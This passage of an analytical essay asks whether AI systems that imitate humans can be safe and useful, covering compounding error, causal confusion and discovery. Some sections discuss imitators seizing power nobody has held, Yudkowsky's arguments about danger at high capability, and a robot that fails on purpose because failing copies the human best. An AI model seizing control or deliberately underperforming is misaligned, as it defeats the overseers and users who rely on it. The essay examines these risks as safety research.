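"Shaking the Foundations" also notes that self-delusion hardly matters when the imitator's observations soon reveal what the demonstrator knew. Reward training should correct some of the errors too, because the model acts for itself and is scored on the results. Self-delusion is therefore mainly a problem for a pure imitator that can't see the important facts, which is often the case in research.

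### Asking people to write their thoughts down

The obvious remedy is to record the hidden steps. MIRI tried this with the Visible Thoughts Project, announced in November 2021. It wanted authors to write text adventures, in which a "dungeon master" describes a scene, a player types an action and the dungeon master says what happens. Authors would also write out the dungeon master's thoughts, such as where the plot's tension lay or which characters knew what. These thoughts had to help produce the next piece of the story, so explanations added afterwards didn't qualify. MIRI's main aim was to make models easier to understand, with better storytelling as a possible side effect.

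MIRI planned for about 100 stories of around 1,000 steps each. Each step would have roughly 250 words of thoughts and a 50-word description for the player, which suggests how much MIRI thought ordinary text leaves out. It estimated that a skilled author would need two months per story, or about 20 author-years for the whole collection. MIRI budgeted $1.2 million, with $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and $1 million for whoever could produce the next hundred.

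By 2023 MIRI was offering $10 a step, and in October of that year it stopped recruiting writers. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* reported that the project was closing. MIRI had hoped to get a new kind of dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation around making it, but neither happened. The field had also changed, and a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 wasn't necessarily useful more than two years later. Leading models now write long chains of thought, but reward training shapes these, so they are not a record of how people think and may not stay readable.

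So the project failed because of cost and organisation, before testing whether training on written thoughts would produce a good imitator. An older doubt is whether people can report their thoughts at all. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

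Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of people's reports depends on when and how they are asked. People who say aloud whatever is on their minds as they work can report it fairly well, whereas people who explain themselves later often construct a plausible story. This would favour recording researchers as they work over interviewing them afterwards. But Ericsson and Simon also held that people stop attending to well-practised skills, in which case thinking aloud will miss them. The biochemist could explain why she dropped two temperatures, but not how she holds the pipette.

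Reports made on the spot contain information that the ordinary record lacks. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with one of 20 language models about two tasks of their own choosing, for up to ten minutes each. During the chats, participants wrote 10,174 private notes on their reasons for sending messages and their reactions to the replies. One person asked for help preparing for a trip. Their notes showed that they were an anxious, inexperienced international traveller who found the model's checklist generic and thought it had overlooked the conference they were going to, but their next message only asked for a structured breakdown.

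Three leading models tried to infer the thoughts from the conversations. Jin and colleagues report that the models' guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, on a scale from 1 to 5 for closeness in meaning. When the models predicted the person's next message, giving them the notes raised the average similarity score from 21.6 to 30.6. The hidden steps therefore affected what people did next, and models trained on an enormous amount of human text couldn't reliably fill them in. These models were reward-trained, so a pure imitator might do better or worse. The tasks were also everyday, and a researcher's thoughts over a month should be harder to guess than a traveller's over ten minutes.

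A company can also record more of what people do without asking them to describe their thinking. Meta did this in 2026 with its Model Capability Initiative, which collected employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to teach AI models how people use computers. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), employees could not opt out at first. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents or help to build their replacements. Meta let them pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time, then suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. Meta hasn't said whether it trained any models on the data.

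This kind of logging is close to what Cohen proposed for his household in 2019. It would have recorded the biochemist's deleted pages but missed nearly everything she did away from the keyboard. Meta's experience also suggests that some gaps in the record exist because people want them.

### Recording the brain instead

If people can't or won't report their hidden steps, developers might try to measure them. Some AI training already uses brain recordings, but on a small scale and for a different purpose. *BrainWavLM* (2025) took a model that had learned from recorded speech and trained it further to predict people's brain responses to language, as measured by functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. This improved its predictions by 12.5% on average. Training the original model on the internal features of LLaMA, a text model, instead of on brain data produced most of that gain,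 improving predictions by 11.1%.

Functional MRI is slow because it tracks blood oxygen, which changes over seconds, while thoughts can come and go faster. Training on it may still help models predict faster signals. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that this training improved a model's predictions of recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain. This research concerns how brains respond to language people hear. An AI that imitates researchers would need information about what leads a person to try one experiment and not another, and scanners are currently much further from detecting that.

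Some datasets combine brain scans with thinking aloud. *An fMRI dataset of verbalized spontaneous thought* covers 118 people who each lay in a scanner for ten minutes and said whatever came to mind. The recordings total about 20 hours, half of the biochemist's working week, and the participants were letting their minds wander rather than working on a problem.

### Guessing the thoughts behind the text

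Having a model make up the thoughts behind a text is much cheaper than collecting them from people. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) treats a text, X, as the compressed result of a longer train of thought, Z, and trains a model on both together, using P(Z, X) = P(Z) × P(X | Z). Each such product is one term of the sum over hidden steps that gives P(X).

Their starting material was 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read each passage along with the text before it and wrote the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to it. This produced about 1.1 billion tokens of invented thoughts, more than 20 times as much as MIRI had hoped to get from its authors. The researchers then continued the training of a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems:

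| Training material | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| The 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7% |
| 8 billion tokens of fresh text from the same source | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, with reasoning added | 19.4% |
| The original text plus invented thoughts | 25.4% |

The invented thoughts helped more than a nearly seventeenfold increase in real text, so the steps that authors leave out are useful to a learner. But paraphrases from the same GPT-4o-mini account for about 70% of the improvement over repeated text. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from a more capable model's reasoning, whether or not it resembles what the writers of the pages thought. The other 30% depended on keeping the thoughts separate from the text. When Ruan and colleagues mixed the two together, the score fell to 22.4%.

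They also reduced the dependence on GPT-4o-mini. After brief training on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, the small model wrote its own, with four candidates for each passage. The method favoured candidates that were simple and made the passage more likely, then trained a new model on the selected ones. The models improved over at least three rounds. This method is close to a working way of inferring hidden steps from their effects.

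Other papers extend the idea. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) adds generated thoughts to training runs of up to 100 billion tokens and finds consistent gains across model sizes, especially on tasks that need reasoning. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) has a teacher model insert thoughts at suitable places in ordinary training text. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) comes closest to recreating the work that leaves no trace. It takes finished software projects and reconstructs a process that could have produced them, including the overall plan, the order in which a programmer might have written the files, and the use of tools.

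These methods infer thoughts that could have led to the text, which may not be the thoughts the writer had. Ruan and colleagues describe GPT-4o-mini's thoughts as a proxy for human ones, and note that their examples are consistent and clean in form, whereas real thinking is messier. A model that had to reconstruct the biochemist's week from her paper would probably write a sensible route from her question to the point on the graph. Nothing in the paper would lead it to include the spoiled solution or the two pages she deleted, although learning to recover from such setbacks is a large part of learning to do research.

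### Does good prediction recover the hidden steps?

A defender of imitation can reply that nobody needs to record the hidden steps, because a good enough predictor has to reconstruct them. These steps affect what people write, so a model that works them out will predict better, and training rewards better prediction. The multiplication case from Marks and colleagues is an example of this.

The reply seems right for some hidden steps. In mathematics and programming, each line depends tightly on reasoning that the author may not have written out, and there are often few ways to get the next line right. Ruan and colleagues' small model got better at mathematics by guessing that reasoning, even in the rounds where it generated the thoughts itself. Item 32 is too strong if it means that none of the thinking behind the words can be recovered from them.

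The reply is weakest when the hidden step doesn't affect the record. Even a perfect predictor couldn't recover the pump's click from the notebook, because the notebook's contents are equally likely whichever readings had bubbles in them. The same problem applies to bench skill, because the paper reports that the enzyme preparation worked, and many different ways of moving one's hands would have led to the same sentence.

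Some hidden steps leave traces in the data, but a model can reproduce the data without representing those steps separately. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) examines this problem in trained language models, whose answers mix different strategies for solving a problem. The researchers added a variable meant to represent the strategy. Under standard training, the model could ignore this variable and still match its earlier outputs perfectly. A different training objective recovered strategies that lined up well with the reference ones, at least on a controlled set of algorithmic tasks. The model's behaviour contained information about the strategies, but training it to match the outputs was not enough to separate them.

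Whether an imitator reproduces the unrecorded steps in human thinking matters more for safety than for usefulness in research. A research assistant that multiplies by an unfamiliar method is still useful if its answers are right, and so is one that finds a proof through thoughts no mathematician ever had. But the argument for trusting an imitator is that it will keep acting like a person. If a model fits the record using different hidden steps, we have no assurance that it will do so in circumstances unlike any in the record.

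## What does an imitator do in situations no demonstrator has faced?

An imitator can face situations the demonstrator never did, either because its own mistakes lead it there or because the world changes after the recordings stop. Developers can calculate an upper limit on the damage from accumulated mistakes because they know how often the imitator errs on familiar work. They can't do the same for changes in the world, because they couldn't measure its errors under the new conditions during training.

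### How small mistakes add up

Suppose an imitator learns to steer a bicycle from recordings of a commuter's rides. She is a good cyclist, so the recordings almost always show her in the middle of the lane. If the imitator steers slightly too far to the left, it ends up closer to the kerb than she ever was. It has no example of how to get back, so its next move is more likely to be wrong too. Researchers call this compounding error.

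Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how many mistakes an imitator can make, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the imitator's average chance of a mistake per step is ε in the situations the demonstrator gets into, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. The number can grow with the square of T because a longer run gives the imitator more chances to make a first mistake, and after that mistake it may keep making others for the rest of the run.

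With 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, the limit is an average of 10 mistakes. An imitator reaches it only if all of its error falls on the first step, so that it has a 10% chance of getting that step wrong and then gets every later step wrong too. If the first mistake is equally likely at every step and the imitator still never recovers, the average is about 5. An imitator that recovered straight after each mistake would average 0.1.

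Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The engineer trains an imitator on recordings of the expert and lets it act. The expert then says what she would have done in each situation the imitator got into. The engineer adds her answers to the data, trains a new imitator on all of it and repeats the process. After a few rounds, the data include many examples near the kerb.

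DAgger's guarantee is that the extra cost grows as uTε, plus a constant. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a quiet road u is about 1, and the part that grows with T comes to 0.1 in the example. On a cliff path u could be as large as T, and then DAgger gains nothing. This ε also differs from the earlier one because it covers the situations that the imitators got into, which may be harder than the expert's. DAgger also requires letting a half-trained imitator act. That was fine for Ross and colleagues, who tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., but it is a bad way to learn a job where one mistake is a disaster.

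### Does the error have to grow with the length of the task?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the T² growth can disappear if the engineer trains the imitator with the negative-logarithm score that language models use. For years, many researchers had thought this growth was unavoidable when learning from recordings alone. The logarithms of the probabilities of single steps add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole run, so training on steps also fits the distribution of whole runs. The chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run then has an upper bound that doesn't depend on T.

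If a whole run is worth at most R points, the imitator's expected shortfall is at most

8R × ln(2M/p)/n,

where M is the number of policies that training chooses between, n is the number of recorded runs, and p is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recordings and a p of 1%, the shortfall is about 1.5% of R, whether the run has 100 steps or 100,000. If every step is worth a point, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, but not to T².

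The result holds only if the imitator uses one set of parameters for every step, as language models do. The formula also assumes a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. People vary, and for a varied demonstrator, halving the worst-case shortfall takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the imitators fell no further behind on longer tasks. Their results on text generation were similar but less clear.

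The hardest condition to meet is that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's true one, because no trainable program is likely to match a person exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed that without this condition, error can again grow with the length of the text. Ordinary next-token training can do worse than the best model it could have chosen by a factor proportional to that length. Any training method that adds up separate scores for each token has the same weakness. A method that avoids the growth exists, but it is computationally impractical.

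Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example of how this happens in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*. A model writes sequences of, say, 10,000 zeros and ones. In one context out of 10,000, the right sequence is all ones. In every other context, each digit is a fair coin toss. A single setting between 0 and 1 controls how far the model leans towards ones, strongly in the rare context and very slightly elsewhere. At 0, the model is wrong only in the rare context. But the logarithmic score penalizes getting 10,000 digits in a row wrong so heavily that training pushes the setting up to 1. In ordinary contexts, the model then writes a one 50.25% of the time, which adds about 25 ones to a sequence. On the paper's distance measure, the model's total error rises from 0.0002 to about 0.06, so training has made the error some 300 times larger than it needed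 to be.

For a simple class of models, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient method whose factor grows only with the square root of the length. They also proved, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard to compute, that no efficient method restricted to that class can do better in general.

Experiments suggest that this problem matters in practice. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), imitators fell further behind the expert as tasks got longer. Foster and colleagues, whose models could represent their expert, had earlier found that this gap grew little. The limits of the model therefore seem to matter more than a shortage of recordings. The same problem arises when the demonstrator has information the imitator lacks, because no rule based only on what the imitator sees can match the demonstrator.

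Continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, make compounding errors much worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and predictable and disturbances die out on their own. In one of their simulations, sending no commands eventually worked better than every learned policy. They found that it helps if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations or the imitator commits to several actions at a time.

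*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) quantifies the benefit of committing to several actions at once. In one difficult setting, an imitator that looks only at the current state can multiply its error by 2^T over T steps. Choosing k actions at once limits the factor to roughly (k+1)^(T/k). For 40 steps and eight actions at a time, the factor drops from about a trillion to about 59,000. An imitator that acts on an out-of-date observation gets the same benefit, probably because its latest errors haven't yet affected that observation.

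### When a model reads its own mistakes

Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens, so the exponential results don't apply to them. But a language model's output becomes part of its input. A page with several arithmetic mistakes probably came from a careless writer, so more mistakes are likely to follow. A faithful imitator that has made a few errors should therefore make more.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a very easy task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. A model that got 99% of steps right, with independent errors and no corrections, would have an even chance of getting through 69 steps without a mistake. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best had less than an even chance of reaching turn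 15 without a mistake.

Part of the reason was that the models' accuracy fell as the conversation went on, whereas people usually get better at a task as they repeat it. To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors a model's own history contained, the more it made at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected.

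Models that think before they answer didn't have this problem, and the best of them in 2025, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. But those models had learned to think by reinforcement learning, so we can't infer from their success whether a pure imitator could avoid the spiral. It might avoid it by copying people who check their work, if the record contains enough of them.

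### Learning the wrong reason

Suppose the imitator makes no mistakes on familiar work, but the world changes. What it does next depends on which rule it learned, and several rules may fit the recordings equally well.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a program that learns to drive from video showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program can predict braking very well with the rule "brake when the light is on", and it passes any test on recorded drives. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until something brakes. An identical program with the dashboard masked learns to watch for pedestrians and drives well. The copycat problem from the opening section, in which an imitator repeats the last recorded action, is another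 case of the same confusion.

More information can make an imitator worse, and tests on recordings may rank the worse imitator higher. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from an earlier driving study in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A program given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it. But when the programs drove, the one given the path covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied a lot.

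One remedy for an imitator that relies on the wrong inputs is to train a policy that can work from any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset the expert uses. With 20 inputs, there are about a million subsets, and identifying the right one takes information from outside the recordings. The engineer can ask the expert what she would do in situations where versions of the policy that use different subsets disagree. The engineer can also run the versions and favour those that earn the most reward, but this second method gives up pure imitation.

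The problem persists in 2026. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and lists recent cases, including robots that base their actions on the camera angle and ignore the instruction. So far, each case has needed its own fix, unless an expert answers questions throughout training, as in DAgger.

Rules that fit the same data often conflict only when the world changes. The commuter's summer log fits both "cycle unless it's raining" and "cycle unless the road is slippery." These rules conflict on the first snowy morning, when the road is slippery but it isn't raining. No amount of summer data would have shown the engineer which rule the imitator had learned.

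### The robot that copies best by always failing

Sometimes an imitator can't do what the demonstrator does, however well it understands her. Christiano's example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person who sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds, and the person never takes that long. It can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person failing.

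The best way for this robot to match the person is to fail every time. To see why, say the person stacks the blocks quickly in 90% of trials and fails in the other 10%. The training score is

−0.9 × ln Q(quick) − 0.1 × ln Q(fail),

where Q is the robot's probability for each action, and lower scores are better. The robot can't raise Q(quick), so it can improve its score only by raising Q(fail). Any probability it gives to stacking slowly is wasted, because the person never stacks slowly. The KL divergence in the other direction gives the same answer even more firmly, with an infinite penalty for a single slow success.

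Here the user wants something no demonstrator has done. Christiano concluded that when exact copying is impossible, "it won't do anything I wouldn't do" is no longer a guarantee, and isn't even what we should ask for. Scoring whole outcomes instead of single steps would solve this case, since a robot that stacks the blocks slowly but succeeds nine times in ten succeeds about as often as a human. But someone then has to decide which differences from human behavior to ignore, and a difference in speed is not always harmless.

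In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen replied that a good imitator will still learn all the human behavior it can. He said that people who want it to simply get the blocks stacked are wishing for a safe AI that pursues goals. That seems fair, but it doesn't solve the usefulness problem. An AI that can't hold a pipette might match the biochemist most closely by copying the days when she gave up early.

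### Power that nobody has held

The most important situation missing from the record is total control over other people. Cohen and Hutter rely on the fact that no human has ever gained it, but critics reply that people may have lacked only the ability to do so. Two imitators could act the same way in every recorded situation and still act in opposite ways once they had absolute power. The limit on events that people never cause doesn't help, because it doesn't cover new situations.

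Defenders reply that the record contains plenty of indirect evidence. Someone with $10 million would usually rather invest it than gamble it for a chance at $10 trillion, and a good imitator would share that preference. People also tend to gain power gradually, so an imitator that seized it suddenly would be acting out of character. And there would probably be many imitators, each limiting what the others could do.

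The critics think people gain power slowly because they can't gain it quickly, and that many people would accept a vast fortune without asking for anyone's consent. The defenders' case seems strong enough as a response to fears of deliberate extinction, which would kill the ruler's own family and friends and leave nobody to rule, but it is much weaker as a response to fears of tyranny, which people have repeatedly chosen on a smaller scale. The risk also grows with the number of people imitated. If one person in a hundred would seize control given the chance, and a developer runs 100 imitators that each copy a different random person, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them would try.

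Errors in copying human values add to the uncertainty, though Cohen argued in the 2019 discussion that they need not be catastrophic. He said a model of a person would have to be wildly inaccurate to be completely indifferent to human life, and he didn't think small or moderate errors would end the world. He also expected operators to keep control by giving the imitators incentives to do their work, as employers do.

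In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Wei Dai raised a different concern, that people themselves may be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances. If so, a perfect imitator would be unsafe there too. Better training wouldn't help, and neither would asking the demonstrator, because she would be unsafe there herself. People learn judgement and self-restraint in ordinary life, among others who can object or leave, and we don't know how much of either would survive without those checks.

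This is a problem for Cohen's plan, which would use copies of a contented household to help stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Recordings of the household would be very unlikely to cover that work. Developers could avoid the problem by giving imitators only work that resembles the recordings. The imitators would then be safer, but they would do less of what the plan requires.

### The leap to dangerous conditions

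In items 10 to 12 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky presents this as a problem for all AI training. He argues in item 10 that developers can't make a system safe by letting it act dangerously and correcting it afterwards, since the first bad action might kill them. They have to train it in safe conditions, and its good behaviour must then carry over to dangerous ones.

In item 11, Yudkowsky argues that developers can't avoid this by limiting AI to modest tasks. He thinks that preventing someone else from building a lethal AI would take something on the scale of building nanotechnology, and that a million failed practice runs at that would be too expensive. In item 12, he argues that becoming highly intelligent is itself a drastic distribution shift, because it opens up new options in the world and probably even more in the system's own thinking. Problems may therefore appear that weaker systems never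 had, or return after an early fix seemed to work.

Imitation avoids part of the problem in item 10, because an engineer can score predictions against a recording without letting the imitator act. But the recording would need to include the dangerous conditions, and it doesn't. Item 12 applies less if the imitator's ability stays close to a human's, although thousands of fast copies would have options that no single person has.

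Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that many of Yudkowsky's points about new situations were roughly right but much too loose to support a long chain of reasoning. On item 12, he argued that developers keep training a system as its ability gradually rises, rather than training a weak system and hoping its behaviour survives a jump to high intelligence. He saw no reason for this to change. On item 11, he expected early AI systems to complete large technical projects by learning smaller tasks with quick feedback and combining them, so they wouldn't need training on the whole project. He agreed that developers must get safety right on the first critical try, but thought they could learn a lot from experiments before then.

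These answers work better for AI in general than for pure imitators. Gradual training requires someone to show the right action at each new level of ability, and beyond the human level no unaided person can do that. In his work on copycats, Christiano suggested having people demonstrate with the help of earlier AIs.

Christiano also made a concession about AIs that learn from examples of what someone would do if she were trying to be nice. He thought such an AI would be more likely to end up imitating the physical process that produced the examples than to learn a general habit of niceness. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary situations. In a new situation, the AI might output what the demonstrator's recording session would have produced, including her errors and oversights.

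### Asking when the models disagree

If several rules fit the record, an imitator could keep all of them and ask for help when they conflict. Cohen and colleagues' design uses this idea. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability.

Suppose that on the first snowy morning, the rule about rain gives cycling a 90% chance and the bus 10%, while the rule about slippery roads gives them 5% and 95%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each option, so it chooses cycling 5% of the time and the bus 10%, and asks the commuter the other 85%. Her answer counts as evidence for one rule over the other. On a dry morning in June, the two rules agree, so the imitator doesn't need to ask.

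The imitator uses a number called α to decide which models count as plausible. It ranks its models by how probable they are given the record, and keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every model ranked above it. If the imitator gave the true model probability w before seeing any data, the chance that it ever drops the true model is at most α/w. For example, if w is one in a thousand and α is one in a hundred thousand, that chance is at most 1%.

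As long as the true model is on the list, the imitator's own choices never give an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Asking her what to do can raise the action's total probability, because she might choose it. If the imitator asks with probability θ, that total is at most (1 + θ) times her own probability of taking the action. In the snow example, if the commuter really follows the rule about slippery roads, she cycles 5% of the time and the total comes to 9.25%. An action she would never take still has zero probability. Over a long run these factors multiply, which is why the guarantee for whole events is much weaker than the one for single steps.

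Unlike most earlier theory, the design doesn't need a world that restarts. Its guarantee covers a driving program with only one car, as well as one that gets a new car after every crash.

The guarantee is expensive, though. Cohen and colleagues proved that the asking probabilities, cubed and added up over all time, come to no more than

A × (24/w + 12)/α³,

where A is the number of possible actions. With two actions and the numbers above, the limit is about 5 × 10^19. An imitator could ask a question every second for a hundred times the age of the universe without exceeding it. Their simulated travel agent's imitator did far better than the worst case, asking on about 1.5% of steps, but it had only about half a million models to consider.

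Computation is an even bigger obstacle. In its most general form, the method considers every program that could describe the demonstrator. Restricting it to programs that run quickly makes the calculation possible in principle, but there are about 10^30 programs just 100 bits long, and a useful description of a person would be much longer.

Versions that need less computation train a handful of imitators and ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment in which this made the imitator more robust. But a handful of networks trained on the same recordings might all learn to rely on the brake light, and then they would agree and be wrong. Asking also works only if the demonstrator knows the answer and has time to give it. In research, she often can't answer the most valuable questions either.

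## Can a pure imitator discover anything new?

A long enough series of ordinary steps is almost always new as a whole, even if each step is familiar. So the fact that no demonstrator has made a particular discovery doesn't show that a pure imitator can't reach it by imitating individual steps.

### Typical steps, new sequences

Suppose a researcher makes 300 decisions during a project, each between two options that she is equally likely to choose. There are 2^300 possible sequences of decisions, or about 2 × 10^90. If ten billion people had each finished one such project every second since the Big Bang, they would have covered about one sequence in 5 × 10^62. An imitator that chooses with the same probabilities makes a typical human choice at every step, but it almost certainly follows a sequence that nobody has followed before.

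Ordinary writing works the same way. At the 0.54 or 0.55 bits per byte that Badger and Neligeorge reported for large models, 300 bits is about 550 characters, or some 90 words. A base model that writes an ordinary paragraph therefore nearly always writes a new one. (If real text is more predictable than these models can tell, the paragraph just has to be longer.)

Most decisions aren't evenly balanced, so a better comparison is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 300 tosses is all heads, with a probability of about 2 in 10^14. Any particular sequence with 30 tails is about 4 × 10^28 times less likely, but there are about 1.7 × 10^41 such sequences, and together they have a 7.7% chance. The chance of getting between 20 and 40 tails is about 96%. A typical sequence therefore contains about 30 tails, even though the most probable one contains none. If tails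 stand for unusual moves, such as testing an idea that colleagues think is silly, a faithful imitator makes about as many of them as the researcher does.

Any particular discovery is very improbable, but so is any particular failure. What matters is the total probability of all the sequences that contain a discovery. Let p be the researcher's chance of making a discovery during a project and q the imitator's chance on the same project. If we ignore everything except whether there was a discovery, as with the deleted backups earlier, the divergence δ over the whole project gives

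p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ δ.

If p is 5% and δ is 0.01 nats, q has to be at least 2.5%. The closeness that limits an imitator's disasters therefore also guarantees that it makes at least half as many discoveries as the researcher. But this guarantee weakens quickly as δ grows. With a δ of 0.1, q could be as low as 0.27%, and with a δ of 1 it could be a few in a hundred billion. Existing language models are probably off by hundreds of nats or more over a long document, so this calculation gives no useful guarantee for them.

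Almost all new sequences are useless. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, a theory paper from November 2026, places discoveries on a small frontier of conjectures, with far more falsehoods beyond it. The paper builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which measures how much a sample has missed. If a collector catches 1,000 butterflies and 50 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 50/1,000, or 5%. Similarly, the facts that appear only once in a body of text can be used to estimate the total probability of facts that don't appear in it.

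Discoveries have to come from that missing part, but many of the false statements that language models make up come from it too. The paper's frontier doesn't fully separate the two. An imitator that never went beyond its record would avoid those errors, but it would also never discover anything.

Human researchers also have to find true ideas among many false ones, and they do this partly by checking their guesses. Checking is human behaviour too, and the record contains many examples of it, so an imitator of researchers would do better than one that combined ideas at random. How much better depends on how many of the checks people wrote down.

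### Doing better than the demonstrators

An imitator can outperform the people it copies without having any new ideas, if their mistakes differ. Suppose that in some chess position, each player in the record has a 60% chance of finding the good move and a 10% chance of making each of four blunders. An imitator that samples faithfully also finds the good move 60% of the time. An engineer can then lower the temperature, T, a setting that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.36 for the good move and 0.01 for each blunder. After rescaling, the imitator plays the good move 90% of the time.

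The effect is larger over a whole game, where the chance of playing ten such positions in a row without a blunder rises from 0.6% to 35%. In *Transcendence* (2024), several chess models beat the players who produced their training games once the researchers lowered the sampling temperature. In the paper's theory, the improvement comes from removing individual errors and pooling what different players know. The paper presents no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

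Fewer errors could still help with research. A long proof fails if one step fails, so someone who makes the usual moves without slips may finish an argument that others have abandoned. But lowering the temperature also makes the imitator less likely to produce good ideas that few people have. If one player in ten knows the best move and six in ten prefer the same inferior one, then by the calculation above, the imitator's chance of playing the best move falls from 10% to 2.5%. Over whole runs, the imitator also becomes less typical of humans, because its behaviour moves closer to that of the coin that always lands heads.

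Pooling knowledge seems more promising for discovery. One chemist may understand enzymes and another pumps, and an imitator trained on the writing of both can use both kinds of knowledge. According to the review *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), many discoveries join existing facts in a way that no one had recognised. An imitator that has read far more than any scientist has more facts to join. But it might combine them only if its demonstrators habitually looked across fields, or if the right pair of facts happened to come up together.

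Developers can also run an imitator faster than a person works, or run many copies of it. Suppose a researcher has a 5% chance of solving a problem. If that chance reflects luck during the project, such as which idea she tries first, then the chance that at least one of 100 independent copies succeeds is 99.4%. If it means that one problem in twenty suits the way she thinks, the copies all succeed or all fail, and the chance of any success is still 5%. Real cases presumably lie between these two.

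Running the imitator faster also has limits. At 50 times human speed, a 40-year career takes less than ten months, but an enzyme reaction that takes a week still takes a week. The imitator would also have to behave like the researcher over the equivalent of 40 years, during which she would have learned a great deal.

### Imitators of the past

Developers can test for discovery directly by training an imitator on text from before some date and seeing whether it finds what people found afterwards. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis calls for an "Einstein Test" of this kind to assess artificial general intelligence, which *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes as human-level cognition across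 a broad range of abilities.

Several groups have begun to build the models such a test would need. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The base version is close to a pure imitator of people who wrote in English at the time, but the chat version is not, because the researchers shaped it with feedback from Claude, a modern model.

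Levine and colleagues suggest testing such models on the helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the xerography patent of 1942. They don't report that talkie came up with any of these. They did measure how well it predicted the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, using the same kind of score as in training. Its prediction error rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

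Another of their experiments comes closer to invention. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few short programs in Python, a programming language created decades later, and asked them to write new ones. The models had 100 tries at each problem. They did far worse than models of the same design trained on web pages, but they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were simple one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, talkie was shown a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward. It wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, which is a small edit but suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation.

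Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text written between 1700 and 1913. They tested its general language ability and whether it kept to its cutoff date, both of which are still difficult. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions where guessing gets about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%. A modern base model with 4 billion parameters scored 51.6%. Some of the questions assume modern knowledge, but models at this level would fail to find general relativity whether or not imitation can lead to discoveries.

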